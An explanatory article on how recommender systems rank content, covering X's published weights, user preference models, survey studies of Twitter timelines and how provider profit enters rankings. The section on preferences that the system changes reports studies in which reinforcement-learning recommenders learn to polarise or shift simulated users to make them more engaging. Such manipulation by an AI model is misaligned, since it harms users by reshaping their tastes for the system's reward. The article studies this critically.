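# User Preferences and Provider Profit in Recommender Systems

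## How a recommender system decides what to show

A recommender system is software that picks and ranks a few items for a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. The items may be posts, videos, songs, news articles or products. Recommender systems produce YouTube's home page, the For You feeds of TikTok and X, and the rows of suggested products on Amazon. They cannot directly observe what a person wants or what an item will be worth to the company that shows it, so they use measurable stand-ins, which engineers call *proxies*, such as predicted clicks or expected minutes watched. Someone at the company has to choose the proxies, and that choice can favour the user, the company or both.

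Four parties have a stake in the result. The *user* is the person who sees the recommendations. The *provider* is the company that runs the system, such as Meta, Google or Amazon. *Suppliers*, such as creators, publishers, musicians and merchants, make or sell the items. *Advertisers* pay the provider for places among the recommendations. Many technical papers use "provider" to mean the supplier, so in those papers "provider fairness" means fair treatment of musicians or merchants. Other papers call the supplier the "producer".

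A provider's goals for its recommender system depend on its business. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviewed 228 industry papers whose methods had been tested live on users, and sorted the systems into two kinds. Shops and booking sites want transactions, and often judge a system by the total value of goods sold. News, video and music services want people to stay longer and come back, and make money from that time through memberships or advertising.

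### One request, from start to finish

When a user opens an app, the system has a fraction of a second to produce a list. The models that predict behaviour best are too slow to run on millions of items, so industrial systems work in stages, as Zou and Sun explain. Faster methods first narrow down the items, and the slower model runs only on those that remain. X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it published much of the code behind its For You feed in August 2026.

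A recommender system first gathers candidate items, a step called retrieval. On X, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Phoenix turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This stage produces a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the code with the help of an AI. A post that retrieval misses can't be shown, however well the later stages would have scored it.

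For each candidate post, a model then estimates how likely the user is to engage in each of about sixty behaviours, including liking, replying to, reposting or reporting the post, copying its link, and following or muting its author. X describes the model as a transformer, the neural-network design behind current chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok. An estimate of 0.05 for a like means roughly that five in a hundred such showings would end in a like. The model does not separately estimate whether the post is relevant.

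Sixty predictions do not yet make an order. To sort the posts the system needs a single score for each, and it computes that score with a *value function*, a formula that combines the predictions. The usual value function is a weighted sum. Documents that leaked from TikTok give one short enough to write out, as quoted by Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{like})\,w_{\text{like}} + P(\text{comment})\,w_{\text{comment}} + E[\text{playtime}]\,w_{\text{playtime}} + P(\text{play})\,w_{\text{play}}$$

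*P* is a predicted probability, and *E* is an expected amount, here the seconds the user will probably watch. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much the behaviour counts.

In a hypothetical example, a recommender system compares a video of a bread-baking lesson with one of an argument in a car park, using weights of 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 1 for a play and 0.02 for each second of playtime.

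| | Baking lesson | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P(comment) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| E[playtime] | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| P(play) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Score, playtime weight 0.02 | 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = **2.4** | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = **2.2** |
| Score, playtime weight 0.05 | 1.0 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.6 = **3.0** | 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.8 = **3.1** |

At the first setting, the system ranks the lesson above the quarrel. The two tie when the playtime weight is 0.04. If someone raises the weight to 0.05 and changes nothing else, the quarrel ranks higher, even though the user, the videos and every prediction are the same.

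The system learns its predictions from data, but Milli and colleagues report that employees typically set the weights, using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Researchers have built systems that learn from data how behaviours relate to what a user values, but simple weights remain widespread because designers can understand them and use them to steer the system. Real formulas are also much longer than TikTok's four terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, describes a core of weighted predictions that often carries hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

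After summing each post's score, the system applies the final rules. On X, the first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The system may raise one post from a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and a further step spreads out similar posts. The system selects 50 posts but shows 35, because a separate filter for spam, abuse and other rule-breaking may still remove some. That filter is stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the step that then inserts advertisements may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to content safe for the brand.

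### Published code and weights

Outsiders can seldom check how a recommender system decides what to show. YouTube, Instagram, LinkedIn and Facebook have described the kinds of signal they use, but X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

X, formerly Twitter, has published its recommendation code several times, disclosing more in some releases than in others. Twitter's 2023 release included the weights on ten behaviours, though Messing called the code "highly redacted" in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. X published a new system on 20 January 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that this version was redacted too. The release of 13 August 2026 went much further,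 adding the working weights, the filters and the code that trains the model. X said it also let outside researchers train and run the scoring system before publication, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). It withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules because it said spammers would exploit them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

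The fullest list of the August weights is in a Russian-language news report by Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The figure for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Predicted behaviour (X, 13 August 2026) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply; quote; send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
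| Share by the ordinary button | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Follow an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

According to Social Media Today, a Business Insider reporter independently reviewed the code and found the same values for copied links, replies, quotes and direct messages.

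The weights in X's code multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not a count of actions other people have taken. X's developers added a note explaining this on 14 August, because within a day of the release people had divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to the note, a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance that a user will like a post. The like term adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the post's score. If a report is a thousandth as likely, the report term subtracts 234 × 0.00005, or about 0.012. For an unusual user with a 1% chance of reporting the post, the report term subtracts 2.34, and the post will probably rank at the bottom of that user's candidates.

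So the size of a weight reflects both how much X values a behaviour and how common the behaviour is. This may be why a block counts for less than a mute, even though a block signals more annoyance. It also means outsiders can't tell from the table how much of a typical score comes from likes and how much from copied links. That depends on the predictions for real users, and the data X supplied for experiments is synthetic.

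The numbers go out of date quickly, too. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by July 2026 X had begun to favour posts by people whom the user follows and who follow the user back. In the August code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by such a person. This adds almost nothing to the score of a post that the model expects the user to ignore. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a ranking model that predicts viewing time more accurately and a retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide covered the announcement on 20 October in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, in IBTimes UK, notes that X has not disclosed how much either will count against the older signals, so the August table may not apply to later months.

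### What the signals measure

X's table combines two kinds of behaviour that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. *Engagement* is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment, repost or time spent watching. A *user control* is a setting that governs what the user will see later, such as following, blocking, muting or "see less like this". They also count reports as controls, even though filing one may not change the user's own feed. A like also affects later recommendations, but they class it as engagement because it does not directly set what the feed shows and because it is a social act that other people can see.

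A *quality metric* is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is viewing it. Such scores, which include spam and nudity scores, may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their judgements, or a hand-written rule. An *item-level survey* is a question put to a user about one item, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Providers survey a small random sample of users, so answers are scarce, but this avoids a bias in engagement data, where a minority of very active users does most of the clicking and liking. A provider can also train a model to predict how the users it did not survey would answer, and weight that prediction in the value function like any other.

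*Retention* measures whether people keep using the service, through daily or monthly active users or the number of sessions. It describes a person's behavior over weeks or months, while a value function scores one item at a time, so retention is hard to include in the function directly. Providers look for weights on other signals that will raise retention. Cunningham and colleagues call finding these weights a challenging statistical problem with no agreed solution, because experiments large and long enough to settle the question can test only a few combinations of weights, and ordinary usage data mixes the effect of the weights with differences between users.

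### Four meanings of "maximise"

Critics often say that the algorithm maximises engagement. The sentence could mean at least four things, because a company can pursue a measure at four levels, which Cunningham and colleagues set out. (They write "holdback" where the table has "holdout".)

| Level | What the company does with the measure | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline goal | Sets it as a target for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue |
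| Holdout goal | Compares users who received new features with a group that did not, usually over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users, in posts viewed |
| Launch metric | Uses it in a test of one or two weeks to decide whether to release a change | Change in clicks, in posts viewed |
| Value function | Ranks items by it | Predicted probability of a click |

The levels can conflict even when the measure stays the same. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group. A company that used watch time as its launch metric and had two weeks to decide would probably have rejected the change, while one that used watch time as its holdout goal would have kept it. Both decisions are consistent with the claim that YouTube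 maximises watch time, so the claim is a poor guide to what YouTube will do.

The claim that X maximises engagement is ambiguous in the same way. Taken strictly, it is false of the value function. The August formula subtracts heavily for predicted mutes and reports, and the later rules mark down repeated authors, so a post with more expected engagement can rank below one with less. The claim looks more plausible at the topline level. When Musk announced the October changes, he also posted a chart of "user active seconds", a measure of total time on the service, and said that it was reaching new highs almost every day. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified the figures. Musk's boast does not prove that X's engineers work to that number, but it is relevant evidence about the company's goals, which cannot be read from a list of weights.

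The lack of a term for money in a ranking formula also doesn't show that the company ignores revenue. Its staff may rank almost entirely by predicted clicks and likes because they believe these increase retention or revenue. They may also have chosen the formula's weights through tests in which revenue decided the outcome. Published code can show what a system ranks by, but outsiders depend mostly on leaked documents, court exhibits and what executives choose to disclose to learn about launch metrics and company targets.

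## What users want and what their behaviour reveals

Even a provider with no interest in profit would have to decide what its users want before it could rank content accordingly. A person might open a video app at ten in the evening for a few minutes of clips, put the phone down at midnight and wish she had gone to bed. Whether she wanted to watch for two hours depends on what "want" means.

Her *revealed preference* is the preference her behaviour implies. She could have closed the app after any clip but kept watching, which implies that she wanted to watch for the full two hours. A system that follows her revealed preference will offer her more clips tomorrow.

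Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants, which depends on the question. She might have said that most clips were fun if the app had asked about each one as it ended, but she would have called the evening as a whole a waste if it had asked about that at midnight.

A user's *reflective preference* is what she would endorse wanting after thinking it over. A user who stays up watching clips might decide the next morning that she would rather have watched for twenty minutes and then slept. Or she might decide that she had been worn out, the clips had cheered her up, and she would do the same again. No log or questionnaire records a reflective preference directly, and survey answers are better evidence of it than clicks only if people think before they answer.

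Providers rely mainly on revealed preference because they have large amounts of behavioural data. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that this biases the whole system towards impulse. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore best predict the behaviour that people have thought about least. Lerman draws on existing research in psychology and machine learning rather than a new experiment, and does not settle how large the bias is.

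### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how a well-meaning provider can fail users by relying on their behaviour to judge what they want. They assume that the provider wants only to make users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users, not from greed. They compare the provider to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

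In the model, a user meets a stream of items one after another and has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe what happens:

- *v*, the value of an item: how much system 2 gets from it, on average, while system 2 is still interested.
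- *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the same time. The net gain from an item is *v* − *W*.
- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p*, the "moreishness": the chance that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. When it does not, system 2 decides.

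A session then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, it has a chance of 1 − *q* of being finished after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to tempt system 1. The overrun lasts at least one item with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on, and these add up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. During the overrun system 2 gains nothing and loses *W* on every item. Expected time *T*, counted in items, and expected utility *S* are therefore

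$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

These hold as long as *E*[*S*] is not negative. System 2 foresees the overrun, so if it expects the whole visit to be a loss, the user never opens the app and both quantities are zero. Moreishness increases the time and reduces the utility.

Suppose that each clip lasts a minute, *v* = 6, *W* = 1, and *q* = 0.95, which means the user wants to watch 20 clips on average. The provider can change only how moreish the clips are.

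| Moreishness *p* | Clips wanted | Unwanted extra clips | Minutes spent | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 9 | 29 | 91 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 49 | 69 | 51 |
| 100/101 (about 0.99) | 20 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.995 | user stays away | user stays away | 0 | 0 |

A provider that tested each row of this table in order would see watch time rise sixfold and then fall to zero, as users went "cold turkey". Time peaks at two hours, exactly where the user gains nothing from having the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. The figures are averages, so a user who benefits slightly from a typical visit will still be worse off on many evenings. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how far they will overrun. People who underestimate this could keep coming back even though the app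 leaves them worse off.

Yet a two-hour visit can also be good for the user. If *p* is 0 and *q* is raised until the user wants 120 clips, the average visit again lasts 120 minutes, but the utility is now 600. The provider can't tell these users apart by session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only behavioural data. The problem would therefore remain under a different owner or business model.

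Moreishness is not always bad, because the clips that tempt system 1 are often the ones that system 2 enjoys. Suppose value rises with moreishness, with *v* = 2 + 5*p*, and the other numbers stay the same. Utility climbs from 20 at *p* = 0 to a peak of 101 at *p* = 0.9, where the average visit lasts 29 minutes. Up to that point, longer visits do mean happier users. Visits then keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.992, when they average 139 minutes and utility is back to zero. A company could therefore be right to conclude from early tests that engagement and satisfaction rise together, but wrong to assume that they still do once *p* passes 0.9.

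Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content with the most engagement can differ from the content with the most utility for only two reasons. The more engaging content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. The second reason can apply even when users have no weakness of will.

The two peaks nearly coincide when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If no item's moreishness exceeds *a*, and every item's value lies within *b* of some typical value *v*₀, then a provider that maximises time costs the user at most

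$$2b\,E[T^*] + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where *E*[*T*\*] is the time the user would spend with the best content for her. With a typical value of 6, *a* and *b* both at 0.1, and 20 minutes at the best content, the loss is under 5 units out of about 100. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill whenever the bowl is empty.

The model can help identify which sort of content a provider has. Longer sessions and fewer visitors together point to moreishness, as do users who leave as soon as the app suggests a break. If reported satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Regret is a useful clue, but minimising it is a poor goal because people who never open the app feel no regret about using it.

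Interface design matters as well as content. In an extension of the model, the user picks each item from a menu. Each extra item gives system 2 a better choice and system 1 another temptation, so the menu that maximises time spent tends to be longer than the one best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions, because a user who fears being drawn in is choosier about staying.

The theory shows that a long session is ambiguous, but it includes no data on real feeds, so we can't use it to estimate how much of YouTube or TikTok appeals to system 1 but has little value to system 2. It also makes a value judgement by counting only system 2's preferences. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification beyond the wish to watch them will interpret the same table differently.

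### Clicks do not record how much an item mattered

Users can lose out even when they have no inner conflict about what they want. A click counts the same whether the user mildly enjoyed the item or loved it. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) worked out how this affects people with unusual tastes.

In their model a system shows a user two items at a time, and the user takes whichever is best, or neither if something else looks better. Popular items have the same value for everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and less than nothing to the rest, and average out at zero. If 1% of users are enthusiasts, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them and −1 to everyone else. Doing something else is worth 0. All these values also wobble at random from one occasion to the next, in such a way that the chance of the user choosing one of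 two items worth *V*₁ and *V*₂ is

$$\frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}$$

A screen showing two popular items has an 84.5% chance of getting a click. If the system swaps one of them for a niche item, the chance rises to practically 100% for the 1% of users who are enthusiasts but falls to 75.5% for everyone else. A system that ranks by average engagement will therefore show only popular items. The enthusiasts still click 84.5% of the time, so they seem satisfied, and the system never collects the data that would identify them.

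Besbes and colleagues prove that however far ahead a provider looks, if enthusiasts are rare enough, it gets the most engagement by never showing a niche item to anyone. This holds even though an enthusiast, once found, will click more for years.

They compared that policy with one that first shows each user one popular and one niche item, then updates its estimate of the chance that the user is an enthusiast. If the estimate falls below its starting value, the system switches to popular items. An ordinary user passes over the niche item on the first screen about nine times in ten, so the system stops exploring almost at once for most people. The table shows the effect of exploring, compared with showing only popular items, when enthusiasts are very rare.

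| Weight on the next visit relative to this one | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| Change in average utility | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |

The gain in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all of it goes to the enthusiasts, and the model assumes they get more pleasure the rarer they are. Everyone else does slightly worse. The top row is more informative because it shows that a provider that cares about next year loses almost no engagement by looking for people with niche tastes, while one that strictly optimises engagement will not accept even that small loss.

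Besbes and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, provided that few users liked the niche type. Their model has only one niche, and testing each of the thousands in a real catalogue on every user would presumably lose more clicks. The model also leaves out boredom and preferences that change or conflict.

### What Twitter users said about their timelines

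For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users in February 2023 about the items that the platform had picked for them. They recruited 806 people in the United States through an online work site. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's personalised timeline while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. People choose which accounts to follow, so this second list let the researchers separate the effect of the ranking from the user's own decisions. About two of the ten tweets appeared on both lists. Participants then saw the tweets from both lists mixed together in random order and answered questions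 about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent). Many took part more than once, which gave 1,730 usable sets of answers.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and method of analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. Social scientists commonly call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

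| Personalised timeline compared with newest-first | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all topics | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political only | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry, all topics | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy, all topics | +0.12 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
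| Tweet is hostile to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

Users' stated preferences in this experiment very slightly favoured engagement-ranked tweets over unranked ones overall, although the criticism that ranking shows people things they don't want was true of political tweets. Revealed preference clearly favoured the ranking, since Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the service.

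Milli and colleagues expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their systems for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Their prediction was the only one of the five main hypotheses that the data did not support.

The researchers then used the answers to build a third timeline, which no user had seen. They pooled each person's twenty or so tweets and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

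Asking people what they wanted made the timeline less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. The timeline also became less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

It's hard to say whether this was a failure. People may have answered the survey carelessly and would, on reflection, prefer to hear from opponents, or they may have thought about it and still preferred not to. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, which suggests that people reject some kinds of favouritism when asked but endorse the political kind. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties against hostile tweets instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without narrowing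 the feed to one side, but it meant that the ranking partly reflected the researchers' values.

The third timeline was an exploratory addition with only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and people don't normally read Twitter by rating twenty tweets in a row.

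Asking about individual items also misses why the person who watched clips until midnight regrets it. In the two-selves model, her regret comes from the length of the visit. She may want each clip she sees without wanting to watch a hundred of them, so she could rate every clip honestly and her ratings would not show the regret.

### Can anyone measure what users want?

People who build recommender systems have reasons to distrust surveys. A Netflix engineer who works on recommendations has pointed out that only a small fraction of subscribers ever rate anything, and that people say they prefer uplifting documentaries but tend to watch crime shows. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) revives Xavier Amatriain's 2011 complaint that recommender systems treat the steps between ratings as equal, although ratings only put items in order. If someone gives three films two, three and five stars,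 averaging those ratings assumes that the gap between the last two films is twice the gap between the first two, which she has not said.

The engineer's more basic objection was not knowing how to measure whether a recommender system was aligned with its users. Everyone would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so in that sense the system is already aligned. If Netflix ranked by stated preference and more people cancelled, it would be unclear whether they truly preferred life without Netflix or their stated preferences had been wrong.

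Beating random choice is a very low standard. A somewhat higher one is whether users are better off with recommendations than without them. Somebody in the same discussion said they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because these kept them there longer than they wanted. Even that standard is too low, as the two-selves model shows. The user in the table who spends 69 minutes on clips is better off than she would be without the app, but she still loses half the benefit she could have had.

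*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden quantity, much as psychologists treat intelligence, and infers it from behaviours that each reflect it imperfectly. The designer must first say what the system ought to value, then specify how behaviour relates to it, and then check whether the resulting measure gives sensible results. The researchers tried the method on Twitter with millions of users and judged qualitatively how well it captured value. The method gives engineers something to optimise, but it starts from a judgement about what is worth wanting, which is what engineers needed it to provide.

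The engineer is right that no single number can show what users want, but a provider can still do a good deal without one. When people click on political tweets that they say they don't want, the provider can learn from the disagreement where to investigate, but not whether to believe the clicks or the stated preferences.

### Preferences that the system changes

The discussion so far has treated the user's preferences as fixed, with the system trying to find them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that a system can also gain by changing them, in particular by making users more predictable. He is concerned with *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a long series of steps.

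A short-sighted recommender system picks whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. One that learns to maximise engagement over months may also increase it by showing things that change what the user likes later. Some tastes are easier to serve than others. More content may suit them, or the people who hold them may choose more predictably. If so, trial and error will favour recommendations that move users towards those tastes. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, and without the system having any concept of manipulation.

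*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formalises the argument with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he spotted his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on a fourth article about federal politics, so any accurate diagram needs a variable for users' opinions, which the system can't observe.

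Once the diagram includes the user's opinions, one arrow runs to them from earlier recommendations, because what people read can change their minds, and another runs from them to later clicks. These arrows form a path from recommendation to reward through the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this path "user tampering", and argue that no practical change to what the system records would remove it. They also ran a simulation in which a standard reinforcement-learning method recommended political content. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new opinions would succeed more often.

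In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect such changes before a company releases a system. They represented simulated users' tastes as points on a circle, with everyone starting near the same point. At certain other points users chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement from users whose tastes moved there. The researchers then trained several systems and scored each one's recommendations against users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

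| Engagement, scored by | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users to one part of the circle. Their eventual choices were worth nothing by their original tastes. The short-sighted system also moved users, though less, so a company does not avoid the problem just by refusing to plan ahead.

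The last column shows a long-run system that Carroll and colleagues trained to do well on all three scores. It kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30% of the unpenalised system's engagement, which few companies would consider a small loss.

The distinctions between revealed, stated and reflective preference also become less useful when a system changes what users want. Suppose that a system has gradually made someone enthusiastic about angry political videos. She clicks on them, tells a survey that she wants them, and may well endorse them after long thought. All three measures now agree, but none shows that the system changed her preferences. That is why Carroll and colleagues score recommendations by tastes the user no longer has. They don't claim that those tastes were better,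 and they say that a system should not try to freeze people as they are. A friend who introduces someone to jazz changes that person's preferences too. They propose treating large departures from the expected path of a user's preferences as a reason to investigate.

There is little real-world evidence for Russell's claim. Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which manipulation would be advantageous, and acknowledge that this may not be true in real settings. They wrote in 2022 that the degree of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Reinforcement learning is in use, however. They cite work on it by YouTube and Meta, and report that it significantly improved performance.

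There is better evidence that ranking influences people in some way. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but they differed between runs of the same set-up, and a song's quality poorly predicted its success. This shows that ranking changes what people choose, but not that it changes what they like. On Twitter, readers felt slightly worse about the other political side straight after reading the ranked tweets, though Milli and colleagues caution that the feeling may not have lasted.

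The longer experiments they cite suggest otherwise. Guess and colleagues changed how people's Facebook and Instagram feeds were ranked and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps two weeks to three months later. This is good evidence against a large, quick effect on that one attitude, but it can't rule out slower effects that work through suppliers. Suppliers may learn to post whatever ranks well, which would change everyone's feeds, including those of the comparison group.

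It also did not test Russell's claim, which concerns how systems that optimise for the short term differ from those that optimise for the long term. A direct test would randomly assign users to one kind of system for some months, then offer everyone the same unranked selection and see which group's choices had become easier to predict.

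## What the provider wants and how it enters the ranking

A provider's *provider preference* is the order in which it would rank possible recommendations if it considered only their value to itself, in money or strategic advantage. This is easier to work out than what a user wants, because much of that value is recorded in the company's accounts. Outsiders have more trouble finding out how far the company acts on this preference.

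### Where the money comes from

| Source of income or saving | Recommendations worth most to the provider | Proxies it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Those that keep people in front of advertisements | Time spent, sessions, items viewed |
| Subscription | Those that make people renew | Days active, hours used, cancellations |
| Commission or retail margin | Those that lead to profitable sales | Purchases, value of goods sold, margin |
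| Cheaper licences | Those that satisfy subscribers at low cost | Plays of cheap or wholly owned titles |
| Strategic aims | Those that build up something the company wants to grow | Use of its own brand, new format or new service |

Advertising income is roughly the minutes people spend, times the advertisements per minute, times the price of each advertisement. The provider can raise this income by lengthening visits or showing more advertisements per minute, though extra advertisements may drive people away. In the two-selves model, a provider that earns by the minute would keep the user watching for two hours instead of the twenty minutes she wants.

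A subscription service collects the same fee however long a subscriber uses it. If she has the most reason to renew after a twenty-minute session, the service would do better to let her stop there. But a company that predicts renewal from hours of use may end up ranking items by time spent, the same proxy used by a competitor funded by advertising.

A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more from an expensive item than from a cheap one that sells equally often. Zou and Sun point out that recommending appealing, low-priced items can leave the total value of goods sold too low for the business. Subscribers to a music or film service don't pay separately for each song or film, but the company's costs may still depend on what they choose. If the company pays one studio more per viewing than another, two films that a subscriber enjoys equally are not worth the same to it.

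Large companies combine these sources. Amazon sells its own stock, takes commission from other merchants, sells advertising and charges for Prime membership. The managers of these four businesses could each want a different product at the top of the same page, so even deciding what Amazon wants involves a compromise.

### Three films and one weight

Suppose a video shop can put one of three films at the top of a customer's screen. *User surplus* is what a film is worth to her beyond its price, and *margin* is what the shop keeps from a sale after costs. Multiplying each by the chance that she buys the film gives the expected surplus and expected margin from showing it once.

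| Film | Chance of purchase | Surplus if she buys | Margin if she buys | Expected surplus | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | $4 | $1 | **$1.20** | $0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | $3 | $2 | $0.75 | **$0.50** |
| C | 0.10 | $1 | $4 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

A is best for the customer and B for the shop. C has the largest margin but sells too seldom. If the shop gives a weight of *a* to surplus and 1 − *a* to margin, the scores are

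$$A = 0.30 + 0.90a \qquad B = 0.50 + 0.25a \qquad C = 0.40 - 0.30a$$

A ranks above B when 0.65*a* is greater than 0.20, that is, when *a* exceeds about 0.31. The shop can therefore give its margin twice the weight of the customer's benefit and still show her the film that suits her best. Below 0.31 it shows B, which earns it an extra 20 cents per showing and leaves her 45 cents worse off.

The margin term in this formula is the most direct way for profit to enter a ranking, and the easiest to find for anyone who can read the code.

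A supplier can also pay for a position. If the maker of C offers the shop 15 cents for every showing at the top, C brings in 55 cents and overtakes B in the shop's calculation, although neither the film nor the customer has changed. Or the shop may reserve the top slot for whoever pays. Even if it then set *a* to 1, so that its formula ignored margin, the customer would still see C first.

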